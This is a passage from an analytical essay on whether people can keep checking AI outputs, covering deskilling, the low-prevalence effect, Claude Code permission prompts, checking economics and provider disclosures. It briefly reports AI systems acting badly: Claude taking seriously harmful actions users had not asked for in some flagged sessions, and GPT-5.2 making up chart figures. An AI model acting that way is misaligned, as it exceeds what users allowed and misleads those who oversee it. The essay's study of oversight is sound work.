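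In Liu's second experiment, people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people who had access to the AI and reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. The AI can't have taught them fractions if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems, too few to measure ability well. Differences in ability or motivation could also explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

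Bastani's experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers decided which students got which chatbot. GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm that GPT Base caused, but the experiment doesn't show whether the hints or the teachers' input was responsible. Students who used GPT Tutor did much better during practice but scored no higher than the control group on the exam.

The tenant could ask for a hint instead, such as "which clauses decide when I can leave, and what should I look for in them?" She would then have to open the lease, and she might learn to recognise a renewal clause. That takes longer than reading a summary, and someone who signs one lease every few years may reasonably decide it isn't worth the effort. A trainee lawyer has much more to gain from the practice. But people often want the answer, and 61% of the AI group in Liu's second experiment said they used the assistant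 mainly to get answers.

### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

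*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software was then active on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, so beginners' mistakes can't explain the drop.

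This was an observational study. The days with AI were chosen at random after the software arrived, but the main comparison, between patients examined before and after its arrival, wasn't randomised. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking.

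Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, higher than without AI in the same period but still below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rates both with and without AI. Or the doctors may have become less attentive, with the software making up for only part of the loss. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

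The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear sign of it. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and measured the share of those in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

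| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients in the inexperienced group.

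These results are reassuring but not conclusive. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, close to the drop in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura's team in which detection without AI held steady, but natural improvement over time could have hidden a loss of skill there too.

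The Polish and Norwegian studies may both be right, because they tested doctors in different circumstances. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after people stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors may still have known how to spot an adenoma, but looked less carefully without AI because they had grown used to software pointing adenomas out.

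Even a lapse that faded after months without AI would matter for checking, because most users check an AI's answers while it is still part of their daily work, as it was in Poland. Establishing whether AI causes such lapses would require a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then tests both groups without it.

### How much expertise do users need?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests that users don't need deep expertise to direct an AI system well. For about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model rated the user's expertise in the task from novice to expert and judged whether the session succeeded. A "verified success" required at least one solid sign, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation.

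Sessions rated novice reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. The success rate differed more between novice and intermediate sessions than among the higher levels. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, while everyone else did so 5% to 7% of the time.

Expertise here meant knowledge of the task, not necessarily of programming. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This suggests that users who can't write code can still direct a coding agent, as long as they understand what the code should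 do.

But both ratings came from the same transcript. The model judged expertise by how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The last two largely describe checking, so the study partly shows that sessions with good checking tend to succeed. A session that goes badly can also make a capable user look like a novice, for instance if Claude repeatedly has to correct her. Anthropic compared sessions with similar work, value and subject matter, but that doesn't remove the overlap between the two ratings.

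The success measure also mostly captures qualities visible to users, so a program with a security hole could count as a verified success. An expert and an intermediate user might therefore score similarly even if the expert would catch many more hidden faults.

The study also didn't track how anyone's skill changed. Many of the users who knew their field well probably learned it before coding agents existed, much as Bainbridge's first supervisors had learned to run their plants by hand. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that learners who rely on AI might stay novices for longer. If so, they will miss the step up from novice, which appears to matter most, but Anthropic's data can't show whether this is happening.

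### Which skills can people safely lose?

Some loss of skill does little harm. Many people who use calculators would struggle with long division on paper, but they rarely need it. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect that remembering the syntax of individual functions will matter less in programming as AI tools spread, which is another reason their quiz focused on understanding and debugging.

Calculators are a favourable case because they almost never get the arithmetic wrong. Most wrong results come from typing the wrong numbers, and a rough estimate is enough to catch the large ones. Suppose the bookkeeper multiplies 212 items by $48. She can round this to 200 × 50 and expect about $10,000. If she types 2,112 by mistake, the calculator shows $101,376, which is clearly too high. If she types 221, it shows $10,608 instead of the correct $10,176, which is too close to her estimate for her to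 notice the error. She can no longer do the full calculation in her head, but she can still catch the worst mistakes by estimating, which is a simpler skill.

Losing the skill to catch errors makes checking worthwhile in fewer cases. Under the checking rule from earlier, the bookkeeper's $5 checks, which catch 60% of $500 errors, save more than they cost when more than 1.7% of the AI's answers are wrong. If years of relying on AI cut her catch rate to 20%, the checks would save money only when more than 5% of answers are wrong.

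Now suppose that 4% of the AI's answers are wrong. With her old skill, she checks all 1,000 answers and lets 16 of the 40 errors through. With her reduced skill, a check prevents an average loss of only $4, so she sensibly stops checking and all 40 get through. She also stops practising, which may weaken her skill further. With a calculator that makes one mistake in a million calculations, even a skilled check would prevent a loss of only three hundredths of a cent, so she gives up almost nothing by losing the skill to check it. (These figures are invented too.)

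A user can also do without a skill if something else reveals the errors. How well this works depends on the task and the kind of error.

| Task | What can reveal an error without the lost skill | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large numbers | A rough estimate or a second calculator | A small typing mistake |
| Solving x² = 49 | Putting the answer, 7, back into the equation | The other solution, −7 |
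| Writing a program to sort a spreadsheet | Running it on a file with a known result | Rare cases and security holes |
| Marking polyps | A laboratory test of the tissue the doctor removes | A polyp that nobody noticed |
| Summarising a lease | A link from each line to the clause behind it | A clause the summary leaves out |

Omissions are often the hardest errors to catch by testing an AI's statements, because they leave the user nothing to test. A tenant can notice that an AI summary of her lease left out the renewal clause only if she has a separate list of what a lease summary should cover, or knows enough to read the lease herself. Similarly, a doctor can't send a growth to a laboratory if neither she nor the software has noticed it.

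Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the operator can no longer control the fault. Broken calculators usually give an obvious sign, such as an error message or a blank screen, but language models often fail without one. For example, GPT-5.2 made up figures for charts that were missing. When a system's failures are harder to notice, its users have a greater need for the skill it replaces.

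Not everyone needs to keep the skill. The tenant can hire a lawyer, but this works only if enough lawyers still learn to read leases without AI. Each trainee may save time by skipping that practice, and each firm may save money by letting them, while the profession gradually becomes less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely intervene. A law firm could adapt this by having trainees read one lease in ten in full before they see the AI's summary. If a full reading takes two hours, this adds 12 minutes per lease on average. The firm could also have a senior lawyer mark the important clauses in some of those leases, then count how many of the AI's omissions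 each trainee notices. Repeating the count every year would show whether the trainees were learning to catch them.

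## Can human review keep catching errors as AI systems improve?

People who review AI outputs one at a time will probably catch a smaller share of the errors as errors become rarer. Fewer errors may still get through, because the AI makes fewer. Researchers disagree about the future of human review. Some think it is in decline, some would have people review goals, plans and high-stakes choices instead, and some want AI to help people find errors they would otherwise miss.

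### Why people miss rare errors

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

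Signal detection theory separates two possible causes: sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she says a target is there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much more evidence when targets were rare, with no consistent change in sensitivity.

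Suppose wrong outputs look more suspicious to a reviewer than right ones by two standard deviations on average, and suspicion is normally distributed within each group. If she objects to everything above the halfway point between the two averages, she misses 16% of the wrong outputs and objects to 16% of the right ones. If she raises her threshold by one standard deviation, she misses 50% of the wrong outputs but objects to only 2% of the right ones. Among 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, her false alarms fall from about 155 to 22, and the errors she catches fall from 17 to 10. She catches fewer errors even though she can distinguish right outputs from wrong ones as well as before, and she may have sensible reasons for objecting less.

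Attention also affects whether reviewers catch rare errors. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people on searches where 10% or 50% of the trials contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Older research on vigilance, in which people watch for brief signals over a long period, found that people are slower to report signals when they are rare. An AI's answer stays on the screen, so a reviewer has more time than someone watching for a brief signal, but rare targets in still images are also easy to miss.

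Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much. Caruso's team found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners.

The size of the effect is less certain. Smaller studies in the meta-analysis reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals preferred striking results. The shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. The tenant gets no such feedback on her lease summary, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on her. A programmer who approves commands may get something closer to that feedback, since each approval that causes no trouble seems to confirm the decision.

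Researchers have had trouble counteracting the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes tests of seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them slow down. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, but the bursts also increased false alarms.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

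Anthropic has measured how people review a long stream of mostly harmless requests. By default, Claude Code used to ask programmers for permission before each action, though more experienced users increasingly turned on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for its work.

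The 97% approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users missed, because even a perfectly careful programmer would approve nearly all commands when they are harmless. To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

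Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. An automated check caught far more of the same commands, and Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

With this many testers, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because each tester saw one planted command, so it compares different people. Those who had got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start.

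The testers also weren't working on their own projects. A programmer who could lose a month of her work has more reason to read a command before approving it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weaken the low-prevalence effect, so the testers may well have been less careful than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

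Evidence from real work shows that users let some harmful actions through when they review them. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and in 6.3% of those with manual approval, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful actions in ordinary use, because the sessions were selected for looking suspicious and a model judged the harm.

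Anthropic had an interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it was comparing people with its own replacement for them, which lets the product work longer without interruptions. It also didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. I wouldn't apply the 13.6% to other users or tasks. The broader finding, that people approve most of the dangerous commands hidden among dozens of routine ones, is easier to believe because it fits decades of research by people with no commercial interest in the answer.

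### How usage data changed who does the checking

Each programmer could see only her own approvals, while Anthropic could see approvals across all its users and how people avoided the prompts. It found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Anthropic concluded that the prompts gave little protection, tested this, and changed the default starting 14 August. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps, although its published data covered only Claude Code.

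Users who had chosen their own setting kept it, and others can switch back. But someone who believes she reads every prompt can't use her history to argue against the change, because she doesn't know how many dangerous commands she has approved. Only someone who plants such commands or investigates afterwards can measure that number.

The same data could also have supported redesigning the prompts. A provider decides which actions need approval, so it decides how rare dangerous actions are among the prompts users see. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. If software automatically approves 950 of the harmless ones, the user sees 50 prompts, one of which is dangerous. Dangerous prompts are still rare, but 20 times as common as before.

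### What review adds when errors are rare

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from an AI, and the AI then improves. The 60% catch rate in this example is invented, and the 13.6% comes from Anthropic's test.

| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors | Errors review stops | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2% | 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 2% | 13.6% | 20 | about 3 | about 17 |

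People who rely on the outputs are better off in the last row than in the first, because 17 errors reach them instead of 40. But the reviewer now stops only three errors, since 20 would get through without her. She stops fewer mostly because there are fewer to catch, but also because her catch rate has fallen. At her earlier rate, she would have stopped nine more.

If each check takes five minutes, a reviewer needs about 83 hours to check 1,000 outputs. The time she spends for each error she stops has risen from 1.4 hours to about 31. If she wrongly rejects just 0.3% of the 980 correct outputs, she creates about as many mistakes as she prevents.

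Adding more reviewers may not help. Suppose three people each independently catch 13.6% of errors. If a majority has to object, they catch only 5%, because two people seldom notice the same error. If one objection is enough, they catch about 35%, but they also raise more false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a real case of the first problem. When 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling their judgements raised the miss rate.

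### Do people and AI do better together?

The argument that human review is becoming less effective rests partly on experiments that compare people, AI and the two working together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

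AI agents selected these papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. But the result matches the team's 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down that earlier analysis. The human-AI combination beat people by 0.46 standard deviations on tasks where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations on tasks where the AI was better. More tasks will move into the second group as AI overtakes people at them.

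Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, explain when a person and an AI together can outperform the AI alone. Each time the person rightly overrules the AI, they add one correct answer to the AI's total, and each time they wrongly overrule it, they remove one. So if people change an answer only when they disagree with the AI, the combination gets more answers right than the AI only when they overrule it rightly more often than wrongly.

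In seven medical studies, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. When clinicians reading knee scans disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Overall, 77% of their final answers were correct, compared with 80% of the AI's. When clinicians assessing growths in the bowel kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Overall, 80% of their final answers were correct, compared with 77% for clinicians alone and 73% for the AI alone.

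Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and they overruled it wrongly more often than rightly. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from making the corrections that would still help. Seven studies, five of which used a simulated AI, can't establish this as a general rule. But with any system, the fewer mistakes the AI makes, the more selective people have to be about overruling it.

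### The price of checking

Even a reviewer who makes the best use of her time should catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. The earlier rule for when to check treated checking as all or nothing, but people can also check for longer or shorter. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an independent researcher, models this choice. If an error takes t minutes to find on average, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/t). Let p be the error rate, L the cost of a missed error and R the cost of repairing one, both in minutes. The reviewer should keep going until another minute of checking would prevent less than a minute of loss, which gives

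V = t × ln(p/p*), where p* = t/(L − R)

If p is below p*, she shouldn't check at all. In Lijo's example, t is 5, R is 10 and L is 600, so p* is about 0.85%.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time per output | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

The same number of errors get through in the first two rows because the reviewer always stops checking when the remaining risk falls to p*. A better AI saves her time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI is so good that she shouldn't check at all.

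A user may stop checking too soon. If the true error rate is 10%, a user who thinks it is 1% saves about 12 minutes per output but loses about 34 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors. Few users will do that for each kind of task, but a provider could. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, not on people, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how people behave.

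Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of checking AI's work will limit how much the economy gains from it. Computing power keeps making work cheaper to automate, but verifying it still takes human time. They expect more and more work to be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Companies will have reasons to use this work unverified, because they keep the gains while others share the risk. Catalini, Hui and Wu also consider human review unstable in the long run, because firms that automate junior work stop training future reviewers.

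This argument is theoretical, and its pessimistic half depends on verification staying slow. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find an error roughly halves the number of errors that get through. Linking each line of the lease summary to the clause it is based on could therefore help the tenant more than a modest improvement in the AI's accuracy.

### Moving review to plans and high-stakes choices

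If people can't usefully check every step, they could check the most important decisions instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that having people approve each action is already under strain, and that Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. The alternatives it lists include reviewing plans before work starts, flagging irreversible actions, and letting people redirect an agent partway through a task.

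The 39% rejection rate for plans gives this idea some support because it suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. A plan describes the work in terms of what the user wants, and a user sees far fewer plans than commands. If many plans need changes, she also isn't looking for something rare. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, without having caught an error. Anthropic reported no test with planted faults in plans, so nobody can compare the catch rates for plans and commands.

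A sound plan can also be carried out badly. The bookkeeper might approve "delete old temporary files to free up space" without seeing that the AI's command also deletes a folder of client invoices. Reviewing plans therefore works only if something else checks the individual actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

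AI agent users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked the agents' work more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some kept approving actions or asking for fixes without thinking about the content, and some noticed only later that they had stopped paying attention. These lapses are a reason to decide in advance which choices need a proper review. A bookkeeper, for example, could commit to reading every payment above $5,000, however well the AI has been doing.

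Organisations can do more to keep their reviewers alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks, having them regularly work without AI, and making sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the output. Someone working alone can't follow the last suggestion, since she is usually the one who wants the job finished.

### Using AI to extend human review

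AI can also help by choosing which outputs people review. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI checker judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote among people 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using the human verdict for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

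Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. This combination made over a quarter fewer errors than the AI alone. When the researchers also showed the AI's verdict and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. Once people had more practice at the task, even the evidence no longer improved their accuracy.

A broader test, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), was less successful. It used questions on science, long documents, deception and other subjects. Dividing the questions between GPT-5-mini and people by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect division would have gained about nine points. But the model was about as confident when it was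 wrong as when it was right, so its confidence didn't show which questions to give to people. The participants weren't specialists, and experts might have helped more.

An AI checker can also raise the share of errors among the outputs that people read. Suppose it catches 60% of the 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones. The reviewer then sees about 22 outputs, more than half of them wrong, and no longer has to stay alert through hundreds of correct ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes this arrangement for published AI research. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that a checker had flagged in 60 papers. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. No reviewer would have seen the other 40% unless people also read some of the papers without flags.

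Adding a second AI checker helps most when it misses different errors from the first. If two checkers each miss 40% of errors independently, both will miss about three out of 20 errors. If they always miss the same ones, both will miss eight. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that models share many mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them.

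The overlap in the errors that different AI systems miss is far from complete. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of AI reviews on 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the work caught 42.7%, while one by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. This gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than just a different one, because two reviews by the second model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair.

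All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. The tenant's missing renewal clause is the same kind of error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a similar weakness in AI checks of clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy failed to fix it. The paper also cites a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, roughly the same share as for factual errors. Reviewers' time may therefore be better spent looking for what is missing than rechecking what the AI has already checked.

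### What only users can supply

A checker can compare a summary with a lease, but it needs the user to say what the summary is for. A tenant who plans to sell her business can see that an accurate summary has buried the clause that matters to her, even if she is no better than the AI at reading leases. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that without a separate statement of what code should do, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself.

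Users also know local facts that the AI was not given. Psychologists call some of these "broken leg" cases, after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but a friend who knows that he broke his leg this morning will make a better guess about tonight. The bookkeeper may know that a client changed its business structure last month, which puts an ordinary invoice in a different tax category. This advantage shrinks when she shares such facts with the AI or gives it access to her email, but she will only think to mention a fact if she realises that it matters.

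The user also lives with the consequences, such as owing rent if a lease renews. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that even if an AI could verify its own work perfectly, a person would still need to understand the content and accept responsibility for using it. Understanding matters because a manager who signs off on a hundred reports without reading them accepts the blame for any errors but does not make them less likely.

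Finally, users can refuse an output or leave the provider. Refusing takes less expertise than correcting. The bookkeeper can stop giving the AI foreign invoices after it gets two wrong, even if she never works out why. The tenant can decline to sign until a lawyer has read the lease. A programmer who doesn't trust automatic approval can turn it off, or move to a competing tool if the company removes the option. Leaving costs the provider money, unlike most other forms of user oversight. But leaving is a weak check on errors that users never discover, and it gets harder once a business has built its work around one product.

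## Which disclosures and outside checks would narrow the gap?

Leaving a provider helps a user only if she can find a better one, so she needs to know how good the alternatives are. Erlei and colleagues tested what this information is worth, using the simulated market of AI systems mentioned earlier. Each of their 330 participants made 30 decisions, ten on each of three questions: whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth a few pence, for each right answer.

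Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, based on earlier studies. Each group of participants faced ten systems, of which three, six or nine were lemons. The software replaced all ten after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good system and keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy figure of roughly 65% or 90% for each system. Every good system had the high figure, but so did a third of the lemons, to represent products that do well on published tests and badly in real use. Participants could therefore be sure that a system with a low figure was a lemon, but not that one with a high figure was good.

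If six of the ten systems are lemons, four good systems and two lemons have the high figure. Someone who picks at random from those six will be right (4 × 90% + 2 × 15%) / 6 = 65% of the time. Someone who picks at random from all ten will be right 45% of the time, and would do better to answer herself.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Right answers, picking blindly | Right answers, picking a high figure | Measured gain from showing accuracy, per ten decisions |
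|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 1.2 more right answers |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 more |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 0.3 more, which could be chance |

People who saw the accuracy figures did better than people who saw only names because they chose better systems. They didn't hand over more decisions. Those without the figures learned little from experience, even though they were shown after every decision whether it had been right. They overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when lemons were common. The tenant, who gets no such feedback, would probably learn even less.

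Another 30 participants chose among nine lemons and one good system, with enough information to identify the good one with certainty. They got about three more answers right out of every ten than people who saw only names. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to the good system, which was right 90% of the time. On average, they each earned 147 fewer coins than they would have by delegating every decision, the equivalent of about five right answers out of 30.

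Erlei and colleagues suggest that these people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI, but the experiment didn't test which. The 58% is also a rough figure, because it comes from 30 people. And the market was easier for users than a real one, because every accuracy figure was true and no company could choose what to publish. Still, a single incomplete number helped when people could use it while choosing, and many people did worse than they could have even with complete information. A disclosure rule should therefore be judged by what people do once they have the information rather than by how many pages companies publish.

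### Error rates by task

For the tenant, the closest equivalent to that accuracy figure would be a note beside her summary such as "on scanned leases, 8% of our summaries leave out a renewal or notice clause" (an invented figure). She could use that rate as p in the checking rule to decide whether to read the lease. OpenAI's 2025 results for ChatGPT traffic are the closest real example, but they average across all topics.

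Measuring an error rate mainly takes expert time. To measure a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, a company needs experts to check about 3,000 answers. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work for one task and one version of the model.

Providers can also inflate the accuracy figure, for instance by testing on clean documents or by training the model on the test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, though a poor model can score well if the answers were in its training data.

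An outside tester with a private collection of leases would be harder to fool. But to test a closed model, the tester has to send the leases to the provider, and then either keep buying new ones or rely on the provider's promise not to train on them.

A published error rate is also not a guarantee. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of five AI developers and found that all five offered their services "as is" and disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy. Most also limited their liability to $200 or less, or to what the customer had paid. Those terms are three years old and may have changed. A provider that compensated tenants for clauses it missed would have a reason to miss fewer, even if no tenant ever looked at the error rate. Akerlof counted guarantees among the remedies for hidden quality for this reason.

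### Notices when the system changes

Change notices are easy for providers to issue, since they already know what they changed. Claude's apps, for example, now name the model that wrote an answer when a weaker one was substituted. All 13 companies in the Transparency Index published some kind of change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for a business to be sure which version it is using.

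Users may learn little even from a complete change log. For example, a provider might describe the length limits that made Claude Code worse as "Improved the style of responses." If a provider announced every edit to its system prompt, most users would stop reading the announcements. Some changes also concern safeguards, and describing those changes in detail would help people bypass the safeguards.

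Notices are most useful to someone who can test the system. The owner of the property website could run her 50 marked leases through the system whenever a notice arrives, as well as once a month. The tenant has no test, so her notice would need to include a result, such as the share of renewal clauses the system found before and after the change. Without that result, she learns only that her three old summaries are weaker evidence than she thought.

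### Giving users their own checking record

A provider could also show users how they check its outputs. The tenant might learn that she opened the source document for 3 of her last 40 summaries, and a programmer might learn that he approved most commands within two seconds. Some of the raw data is already in the histories that ChatGPT users can download and the logs that Claude Code saves, but few people will analyse thousands of lines to find out whether they have become careless.

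Such a record can't show what share of errors a user catches unless the provider plants some, as Anthropic did with its hired testers. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners see. With a user's consent, a coding tool could occasionally show her a harmless imitation of a dangerous command and tell her immediately afterwards whether she caught it.

Measuring a user's catch rate precisely would take a long time. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. She could conclude that she misses a fair share of errors, but the range is too wide to show whether she has improved since last year. A planted error in a real lease summary would also be dangerous if she closed the window before the correction appeared.

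The simpler counts have a different weakness, because a user can improve her score by opening every source without reading it. An employer who obtained the record might use it to discipline staff, which would encourage them to do this, so the record should probably belong to the user and be kept from her manager. I still think this remedy is underrated, because it gives individuals information about their own behaviour that only the provider now has, and it reveals nothing about other customers.

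### Usage data for outsiders

Users don't know how other users behave. Providers can narrow this population gap by publishing aggregate usage data, as OpenAI does with its Signals figures and Anthropic does with its studies. Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* lists what such publications could cover, including usage by region, sector and type of use.

In the Transparency Index, companies met an average of 25% of the indicators on usage data and 29% of those on impact. The five usage indicators cover things like how much people use the model, for what and in which countries. The seven on impact mostly concern who uses it and in which products. These are the results for five companies with well-known chatbots:

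| Company | Usage data | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 14% |
| Google | 0% | 29% |
| Meta | 0% | 14% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 25% | 29% |

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, scored at least 80% on both, so high scores are possible. But Wan and colleagues note that such companies say they lack information about how their customers use the models. No company gave detailed statistics on how much its main model is used.

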